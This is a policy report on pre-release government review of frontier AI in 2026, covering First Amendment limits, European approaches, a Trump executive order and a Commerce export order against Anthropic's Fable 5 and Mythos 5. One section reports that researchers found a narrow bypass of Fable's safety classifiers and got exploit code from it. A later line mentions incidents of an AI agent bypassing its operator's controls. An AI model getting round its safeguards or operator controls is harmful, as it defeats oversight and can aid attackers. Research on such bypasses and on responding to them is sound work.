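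Legal scholars disagree most about outputs. Salib (2024) argues that outputs are not protected speech. Others he discusses think that existing law might allow speech rights for a sufficiently complex AI, or that outputs are the programmers' speech. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* argues that outputs are protected, and predicts that most rules aimed at their content would fail in court. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, made a similar argument in a brief in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a companion chatbot. In May 2025 the trial judge was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech.

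Mark expects courts to protect at least some outputs as the speech of the person using the model, and advises legislators to plan for that. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose governance team supervised the paper, presents it as a starting point for further work.

The government can still regulate protected speech, but courts review a rule more strictly if it is based on content. Testing whether Larch can break into a hospital network concerns what the model does, while testing whether it will write instructions for making a pathogen concerns text, so a judge might well call the second test content-based. The government would then have to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. For a content-neutral rule, it would only have to show an important interest and a substantial connection between the rule and that interest.

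The risk of biological weapons might meet even the stricter standard. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that any attack was imminent. Mark sees a parallel with AI that helps someone build a biological weapon, but warns that some judges may find the risk of losing control of AI too abstract.

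The procedure matters as well. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court struck down a state system of film censorship, and from that and related cases come four safeguards for schemes that license protected speech:

- clear standards for approving or refusing;
- a prompt decision;
- access to a court;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

A well-designed approval process would have standards, deadlines and appeals anyway, but the burden of proof is a problem. Drug-style approval puts it on the applicant, whereas the *Freedman* safeguards, if they applied in full, would require officials to show that Larch was dangerous. A draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress in October 2026 would fit this requirement, whatever the company's reasons. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to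 ask a federal judge to halt a model under the bill. Courts require much less of permit schemes unrelated to content, such as those for events in a public park.

The First Amendment will therefore influence how Congress can design an approval law, but there is little sign that it has prevented one. Even disclosure laws are open to First Amendment challenges, yet California and New York passed them anyway. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) treats California as an early test case. When Trump called off an order on model review in May 2026, he cited China as the reason.

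### Europe and Britain chose otherwise

EU legislators modelled the AI Act mainly on product-safety law, though they could have required frontier models to be authorised before release, as the EU already does for medicines. Under product-safety law, manufacturers of most toys and machines check their own products against the rules, declare that they comply and start selling. Authorities inspect later and can order a recall. Only riskier products need a check by an outside body before sale.

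Legislators added most of the duties for general-purpose models late, during the negotiations of 2023. France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. France and Germany also hoped that their young AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, would compete with American companies. Under the resulting compromise, developers have binding duties but assess their own compliance, and the Commission enforces the duties later. Self-assessment works tolerably well for goods whose faults show up gradually and which the manufacturer can recall, but a developer cannot recall open weights after releasing them.

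The British institute's reviews of AI models are voluntary, and developers cooperate because they find them useful. Zvi makes this point in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, correcting a May 2026 New York Times description of Britain as a country with pre-approval. Parliament could make the reviews compulsory with an ordinary act, since no British court can strike one down, but successive governments have not asked it to. A mid-sized country may also worry that developers facing a compulsory review would release their models elsewhere first.

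### From licences in 2023 to thirty days in 2026

In 2023 licensing had prominent supporters in Washington. Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed it before a Senate committee in May, and Senators Blumenthal and Hawley included it in their framework in September. Biden's order in October imposed a much weaker duty to report test results, and his administration asked Congress to do the rest. Senate Democrats had also formed a working group and invited technology leaders to advise it. Three years later, Democratic Senator John Hickenlooper conceded in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* that "there's a perception that we haven't done anything".

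The next attempt was California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and let the Attorney General sue those who did. An early version also set up a state office to receive developers' safety certifications, but legislators later removed the office. The bill did not require developers to get approval before a release, but Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed it. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, so it could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous and give the public a false sense of security. The ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk does not appear in SB 53, which he signed a year later, and New York's governor removed a similar ban from her state's act.

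Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office. In a speech in Paris a few weeks later, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and favored building instead, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. The administration changed course after Anthropic showed in April 2026 that its Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws very quickly. By early May the White House was considering a formal government review of new models, though some officials wanted early access without any power to block a release.

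Reports differ on the terms of the resulting draft order. Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* describes a draft under which developers would share models at least 90 days before public release. Gold and Holmes (2026), in *White House postpones executive order on AI*, describe one version that set the period at up to 90 days, and report that companies preferred about 14. Participation was voluntary by then, but an earlier version would have made it mandatory, according to Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order*.

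Trump was due to sign the order on May 21, but he cancelled the ceremony when some executives were already travelling to it, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had phoned him to warn that reviews could slow the industry. Sacks had earlier indicated that he could accept the draft, but then began to worry that a voluntary system would become compulsory in practice and that later administrations would abuse it. The industry was divided, as OpenAI's chief lobbyist broadly supported the order.

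The order that Trump signed on June 2 allows for up to 30 days of government access before a model goes to partners, while the draft allowed for 90 days before public release. Just Security cites reports that the cut from 90 to 30 was critical in winning over sceptical companies. Officials might still have a model for 90 days before the public gets it, if the developer keeps it with partners for another two months.

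Later that month, the Commerce Department took export-control action against Anthropic under an existing statute, which it could have done even if Trump had never signed the order. The action still made Sacks's fear look justified, and the Center for American Progress, like Conner, counts it among the steps that together amount to de facto licensing.

### What opponents and supporters argue

Trump's own argument is that he does not want to risk the American lead over China. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). The harm from a review would depend on its length and on the size of the lead. A ninety-day review would be a serious loss if American companies were six months ahead, and a two-week review would matter much less. China's own filing process also delays releases, though not to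 test for dangerous capabilities.

The worry about political control is stronger. Loesel (2026) argues in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that an administration that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions. It might start by asking for safeguards against cyberweapons, and a later administration might demand to know why a model disagrees with federal policy. He points to China, where a light registration duty became a licence once officials withheld approval from models with the wrong political content. American developers could at least challenge such a demand in an independent court. Loesel prefers voluntary testing because of the risk of political pressure, but Anthropic's experience over the summer showed that companies can face the same pressure under voluntary testing.

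Other critics fear that large companies would capture the process. Just Security thinks the leading developers gain from a system that depends on officials' discretion, because they have access to those officials. They can help choose the "trusted partners" and present themselves as the responsible ones, while smaller rivals struggle to get in. On this view, making the process mandatory would only entrench that arrangement. The May dispute partly fits this theory. OpenAI, one of the leaders, supported the draft, and Musk and Zuckerberg, whose companies were trying to catch up, opposed it. But the leaders also asked for a much shorter review, which suggests that they saw the review as a burden too.

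Some people who take the risks seriously also doubt that release is the right place to intervene. Encode quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology telling a reporter that many of the worst risks come from companies' internal use of their models. Delaying releases would lengthen the time in which only the companies have their most advanced models.

Supporters reply that voluntary testing lasts only as long as companies want it to. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, argues in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that models become harder to oversee as they grow more powerful (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights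 on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). The public seems receptive, as the same article cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

Supporters of intervention do not all want governments to approve releases. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence), and a campaign called Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development. People who want a halt may see little point in a procedure for approving releases, and many who want audits or incident reports would not go nearly as far as requiring approval. Advocates of intervention have so far been too divided to agree on a bill.

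### Slow rules and few testers

Suppose Congress did pass an approval law. The agency would still have to write the detailed rules, and for an important rule the ordinary American procedure is slow:

1. The agency drafts a proposal and supports it with evidence.
2. The White House budget office reviews the draft, for up to 90 days.
3. The public comments, usually for 30 to 60 days and for as long as 180 on complex rules.
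4. The agency responds to the comments and writes a final version.
5. The budget office reviews that version, for up to another 90 days.

With a 60-day comment period and both reviews at full length, the process takes 240 days, not counting the agency's own work. A separate law on government paperwork requires an agency to get clearance before putting standard questions to ten or more companies. Mark estimates that this can take about 200 days, though some of it can overlap with the other steps. Courts can also strike down a rule as arbitrary if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or explained itself badly. An agency that changed its tests every few months would have to justify each change.

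Developers update models every few weeks, faster than an agency can write rules, but an agency does not need a new rule for every model. Drug regulators decide each application individually under general rules. An AI agency could likewise set the procedure once by rule and keep the tests in guidance that it can revise quickly. Congress could also exempt the agency from some rulemaking steps, and existing law already allows shortcuts for military matters and emergencies.

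Updates remain a problem even for an established regulator. The International Center for Law & Economics points out that US approval of medical devices assumes a static product, which is a poor fit for diagnostic software that keeps learning. Congress has since let manufacturers get some planned changes cleared in advance. That helps with foreseeable changes, but developers often discover what a more capable model can do only after building it.

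Staffing is easier to fix. Before Mythos made officials worry about cyberattacks, the Trump administration had cut money and jobs at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to protect hospitals and power grids. In November 2026 Senate appropriators proposed more funding and protection for the agency's staff. A shortage of experts is a good reason to start a review programme small, but it does little to explain why governments have no power to review releases. Britain has expert testers but hasn't given them that power, and the EU gained its powers before its testing facilities were ready.

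### What Congress could change

Congress can supply legal authority and money, but it has to work within the First Amendment and keep up with the technology. The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, 2026, would supply the authority. Developers would give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before its first release and again before releasing a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days to review the model and could take 30 more. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The fixed deadline should help the law in court.

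Other bills would not require a review before every release. The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Otherwise, the Act would rely on audits and incident reports. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft from September combined a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care for AI companies and an override of state laws. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of that month.

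The November elections improved the prospects for legislation. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. If Trump vetoed a bill, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber, including about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans even if every Democrat voted in favour. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has said he hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk. But in early December the Associated Press found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. The leading proposals it listed included safety standards, independent evaluation, incident reporting and a kill switch, but no requirement to get approval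 before a release.

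## The 2026 export-control order and other interim restrictions

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models without a licence. The company had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it.

### From release to shutdown

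Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block anything resembling a dangerous cybersecurity task. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity. (Some accounts date Mythos 5 to April, but the model that partners tested then was an earlier one, Mythos Preview.)

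Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. None found a bypass that worked across a wide range of tasks, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower bypass. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report within three days of the launch.

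Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* relays an unnamed source's account from Axios. According to the source, officials contacted Anthropic at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, and told it to roll back both models because of a national security threat, which they did not describe. The company reportedly had 90 minutes before it would face licensing restrictions. The source also said that the government had tested Fable before release and approved its deployment.

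The 90-minute deadline appears to have been an informal ultimatum, although many later accounts, including Mondaq (2026), attach it to the formal order. By Anthropic's account, the company received the letter at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after a 90-minute deadline counted from the call would have passed. The order took effect immediately, leaving no time to comply.

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Late that night, Anthropic announced it had cut off all customers. It called the order a misunderstanding.

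Officials may have wanted to keep Fable from Americans too. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that they did, and that they knew Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the model altogether. An official had told Axios that the model needed to stay locked down until the government's own security apparatus was "hardened", which might take a few weeks. That sounds like a reason to keep Fable from everyone, rather than only from foreigners.

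### How access returned

*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic flew a senior technical team to Washington over the weekend. Company staff met Commerce officials on Monday, June 15, and Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, later met Lutnick. Fortune (2026), citing people familiar with the talks, reports that officials promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic had dealt with the government's security concerns.

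Access came back in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations on a list attached to his letter, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable remained unavailable until he withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and customers regained access to it on July 1.

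The order was therefore in force for 18 days, while the public went without Fable for 19. S&P Global (2026) calls this a partial reversal, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as saying that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", which leaves none in place. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to other Glasswing partners, but when it announced the withdrawal on June 30, it was still coordinating with the government over which of them would get the model.

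Fable returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. The drawback is that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company made four commitments as well:

- to give government testers expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
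- to tell the government quickly about serious bypasses and share the fixes for testing;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work towards a common, voluntary standard for the industry.

Anthropic does not describe these commitments as conditions for lifting the order. Lutnick attributed his decision to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the risk of a product reaching unintended users. The order formally concerned only nationality, but the new classifier treats Americans and foreigners alike. Mondaq notes that Anthropic did change its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what the company had changed to prevent foreign access.

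### How dangerous was the bypass?

Lutnick justified the order in the letter by the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account from David Sacks. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides showed officials a bypass that could make a cyberweapon work. The administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, the company refused, and the administration used export controls as a last resort. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

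Anthropic disputes nearly all of this. It says that officials gave it only verbal evidence, and that the vulnerabilities Fable found in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known. In the company's own tests, several weaker models found the flaws described in the Amazon report, and every model could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. Anthropic also says that government testers who examined the old and new safeguards agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

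The published evidence favors Anthropic's technical argument, but Anthropic wrote most of that evidence. The government has published no tests of its own. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's "evaluation of the risks". When lawmakers asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

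The government had some reason for caution. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and Fable differs from it only in its safeguards. Officials who had just heard of one bypass could not know whether a worse one would follow, so a short pause for Fable might have been sensible. But concern about Fable's filters does not explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which partners already had with fewer filters to defend their systems. The order also kept the models from Anthropic's foreign staff for two weeks, when they might have helped with the repair.

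Critics suspect that the June order was retaliation against Anthropic. In February the Defense Department had designated the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that a federal judge found the designation to be an unconstitutional abuse of power. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Allies of the administration deny any link. Even the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which is hostile to the administration's action, allows that it may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Commerce published neither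 its evidence nor a standard, so outsiders can't tell whether the order was justified or vindictive.

### How export law reached a hosted model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the Export Administration Regulations, which determine what US companies need a licence to send abroad. BIS usually controls products by putting them on a public list. It can also tell one company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular transaction now needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, without public comment. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Kessler told the committee that BIS does not need their formal sign-off to send an "is informed" letter.

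BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before issuing a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) accepts that the instrument was not new but calls this order's breadth unprecedented, because the order covered every foreign national in the world.

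The order's breadth fits poorly with the provisions that Lutnick cited. One concerns military-intelligence use by people from specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the order applied to nearly everyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident, and that Lutnick did not identify any such use of the models. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the same section requires.

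#### Does a chatbot's answer count as an export?

The order relied partly on the deemed-export rule. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in its own laboratory, the regulations treat this as an export to Canada. The rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. Whether Commerce could restrict a foreigner's use of Fable inside the United States therefore depends on what, if anything, Anthropic releases when Fable answers a question. Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities.

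The model's weights are the easiest part to treat as controlled technology, but customers of a hosted model never receive them. A control on weights would therefore affect few people other than foreign employees who work with the weights directly.

Individual answers might also count as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. An answer that helps somebody build a controlled hacking tool could qualify. But the order covered every answer, including recipes and poems. Commerce would therefore have to argue that the filters were too weak to block dangerous answers, a point the two sides disputed.

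The third possibility, which Commerce apparently chose, is that using the model is a release. This is the hardest to defend. BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Harvard Law Review also draws a comparison with ordinary software, for which the deemed-export rule covers source code, which people can read, but excludes object code, which computers run, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

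Congress also seems to have doubted that the existing law covers remote use. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled US technology remotely. BIS itself had pressed for the bill, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), but it has not become law.

Commerce's best reply is probably the risk of distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of copying its models' abilities this way, so it could hardly deny the risk. Because distillation takes so many queries, it might justify limits on bulk use or on users from certain countries, but it is a poor reason to stop a Canadian lawyer from asking one question.

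Anthropic might also have argued that the regulations exempt software already in wide circulation. Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter became public, called the legal authority plausible but doubted that it covered remote use. Harvard Law Review, which had access to the letter's text, called the legal backing "novel and uncertain".

#### The other powers available

The administration had other options in June, but none was clearly stronger. The ordinary method would have been to put the models on the control list. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had created a category for the weights of advanced models, but four months later the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the rule, saying the rule would have "stifled American innovation".

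Sanctions law goes further in one respect, because the Treasury already uses it to stop companies from providing certain cloud services to Russia. But Congress has barred the use of that law against "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. A separate executive order on threats to communications technology covers products coming into the country from foreign adversaries, so it was a poor basis for restricting an American product sold worldwide.

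### Other stopgaps

Some weeks earlier, the White House had restricted Anthropic without issuing an order. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic wanted to give more organisations access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, and officials refused to allow it. Zvi, writing in May, doubted that they had any legal power to refuse, but Anthropic complied anyway. The European Union had been pressing for access for its important companies, so the refusal also affected foreign organisations that wanted to find security flaws in their systems. Anthropic received no formal decision it could challenge in court. Zvi was sympathetic to reviewing the most capable models but warned that informal decisions make planning impossible.

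Italy's orders were much more formal. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. It objected that ChatGPT had no proper legal basis for using personal data in training and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy. Within two weeks the authority published a list of required changes, with deadlines, and ChatGPT returned on April 28. The order did not concern dangerous capabilities, but the case shows that a regulator can act immediately under a permanent law and still tell the company what it must do to resume service.

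The same authority acted against DeepSeek in January 2025, after the company claimed that it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law. The authority could order DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in its own service, but it had no comparable control over the company's open-weight models.

Unlike these measures, India's short-lived advisory of March 2024 called for permission before release. It also applied to a class of models, while Commerce and the Italian authority acted against named companies.

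### Speed without a procedure

The main advantage of the June order was speed. Anthropic withdrew both models on the evening the letter arrived, whereas the European Commission would normally have to request information or evaluate a model before restricting it. The order was also binding, and Anthropic obeyed it despite publicly disagreeing with it. If Sacks is right, officials had already tried and failed to persuade the company to fix or withdraw Fable.

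Officials would still need an emergency power even with a standing approval process. Government testers examined Fable before its release, but researchers found a new bypass within days. Even a careful reviewer will sometimes approve a model and later learn something that would have changed the decision. That is a reason to write this power into law, as the Center for American Progress and others propose.

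The order lacked a procedure. Rep. Liccardo and his colleagues asked what evidence had persuaded the department, whether other public models had the same abilities, what would get the restriction lifted and who would decide. A developer would need the same answers to judge whether its own next model risked a similar restriction. Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass were enough for a recall, no frontier developer could release a model, because every safeguard in use has some similar weakness.

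With a few days' notice, Anthropic might have been able to keep the models available to Americans by building a nationality check or restricting only the functions that worried officials. Instead, its customers lost both models without warning. One customer, the legal-technology company Legion, had staff in Canada who used the models.

The restriction had no end date, which gave Commerce strong leverage. Anthropic had to negotiate while its newest products were off the market, and Commerce never had to justify keeping them off. The case ended in under three weeks partly because both sides wanted it to, but the letter would have let Commerce keep the restriction for a year unless a court intervened.

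The order also left the status of later versions unclear. Lutnick named two models. Suppose the developer of Larch, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, received a similar letter, strengthened its filter and renamed the product Larch 2. The company could not tell from the letter whether the new version needed a licence, or whether a stronger filter was enough to avoid another letter. OpenAI could at least see from Italy's list of conditions what it had to maintain in future versions.

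### No ruling and no general rule

By early December 2026, no court had ruled on the June order and no agency had turned it into a general rule. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Legion sued on June 23 in the federal court in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Whether using a model counts as an export therefore remains an open question, and any short restriction is likely to end before a judge can answer it.

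Kessler told the House committee that he expected the government to develop more rules on frontier releases, and pointed to the June executive order as the framework for now. When a member asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI had already limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request while the order against Anthropic was in force. That order has since ended, but developers still face the threat of another, even though its legal basis is untested.

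BIS issued a major export rule in November, but it concerns chips. Since November 19, companies have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China and certain other countries. The bureau also gave itself new power to send "is informed" letters about such chips, and it is taking comments until January 19, 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

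The rule moves the bureau closer to controlling remote use, after years of advising that providing computing power was not an export. WilmerHale thinks it is unclear whether the bureau has the authority for the whole rule. If courts uphold it, Commerce might cite it in a future dispute over access to a model. But the rule still depends on companies shipping hardware across borders, and someone who sends a question to Fable receives no hardware. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the bureau also used the November rule to delete the unenforced control on model weights. Unless the bureau writes a new control, it will probably need another private letter the next time it restricts the export of a model.

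## Voluntary government testing before release

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models before others get them. The order gives officials no power to refuse a release. The administration finished the detailed rules in August and has kept them private. The best-documented case so far is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Officials reportedly approved its first customers one by one, and the public got the model 13 days after those customers did.

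### Section 3 of the order, step by step

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up the arrangement, with the National Security Agency (NSA) acting for Defense. They only had to consult the Commerce Department, although Commerce houses the centre that went on to test GPT-5.6. In the text printed in the Federal Register, the arrangement has five parts:

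1. Benchmarks. Officials develop a classified process for measuring a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and set a threshold.
2. Designation. The director of the NSA decides whether a model crosses the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. A developer can ask about a model that is still in development.
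3. Access. The developer gives the government a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. Partners. The developer and the government work together to select the partners that will get early access.
5. Disclaimer. Nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models.

The benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities. Larch, the hypothetical model from earlier sections that can break into hospital networks, would be an obvious candidate for designation. A model that could help somebody make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order.

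Keeping the benchmarks classified makes it harder for developers to tailor a model's training to them, and for attackers to learn which abilities worry the government most. But it also means Larch's developer has to ask officials whether the order covers its model, and they share their assessments "as appropriate". In Europe or California, the developer could check its model against a published computing threshold.

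The order counts the 30 days back from the date trusted partners get the model. (The word "other" suggests that the government itself counts as a trusted partner.) News reports often misstate this, counting from the later public release instead. Fortune (2026) described access before "broader release", and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* described previews before models reach the public. If Larch is due to go to partners on February 1 and to the public on March 1, the government could have it from January 2. If the 30 days were counted from the public release, officials would first see it on January 30, two days before the partners.

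Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offers a week still meets the order's terms. Officials don't have to report their findings or finish by any date. The order doesn't specify what happens if a developer skips the partner stage or changes the model after officials have tested it.

The choice of partners matters because the order also tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models, where appropriate, to strengthen their defences. In July the administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws with private companies. Unnamed people told CNBC, in the report that ChinaTechNews republished, that Gold Eagle would let the White House decide which companies get new models, and that partners would need explicit government approval from then on. Such control would go well beyond the order, under which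 developers "collaborate" with the government on choosing partners.

The disclaimer only prevents Section 3 from being used as authority for mandatory licensing. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) describes the order more broadly, as barring mandatory licensing. Another clause preserves the powers that departments hold under other laws, so the Commerce Department could restrict Anthropic's models ten days later without breaching the order. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that felt coerced could not sue to enforce the disclaimer.

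### The unpublished framework

On Monday, August 3, an unnamed White House official said the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. White House staff presented the final version to companies the next day. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the White House, including Meta and Nvidia, agreed to it. They could not take the document home. The White House did not let them scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*.

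Everything known about the contents comes from unnamed sources, mainly those who spoke to Nolan and to Axios for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*.

| Question | What unnamed sources report | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | What counts as "state of the art" or as a national security risk |
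| How finished should a model be? | As close to public release as possible | Whether later changes call for another review |
| Who reviews it? | Officials from several offices, with no single agency in charge | Which officials, and who speaks for the government |
| How do reviewers protect it? | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access | Whose employees |
| Who gets early access? | "Trusted partners" | Which organisations, and whether foreign governments qualify |
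| Does it cover incidents? | It has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that a model causes before release | Whether companies must tell the government privately |

The reported definition is so vague that one of Axios's sources summed it up as the government telling developers "you know what I mean". In practice, the NSA's classified threshold may determine which models qualify, but it is based on cyber capabilities, while the definition covers national security risks in general. A developer with an unusually capable biology model would not know whether to offer it for testing.

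Asking developers for nearly finished models lets officials test roughly what users will get, including the safeguards. But by then the developers have usually planned a launch, which leaves them few weeks to fix any serious problem officials find.

The line about employees could matter most. Nolan takes it to mean that a developer's own staff might lose some access to the model while the government reviews it. On that reading, a voluntary framework could limit a company's use of its own unreleased model, which none of the laws described earlier does. But the order requires protection against "insider risk" when the government holds a model, and the reported limits fit that purpose at least as well if they apply to government employees. Outsiders cannot tell which reading is right without the text.

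Federal agencies have since partly filled the gap on incidents. On October 16, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing, such as an AI agent bypassing its operator's controls. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies ask companies to share incidents and near-misses with the government, and to give the public details where appropriate. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* confirms the main points. The practices are separate from the framework.

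#### Pressure to publish

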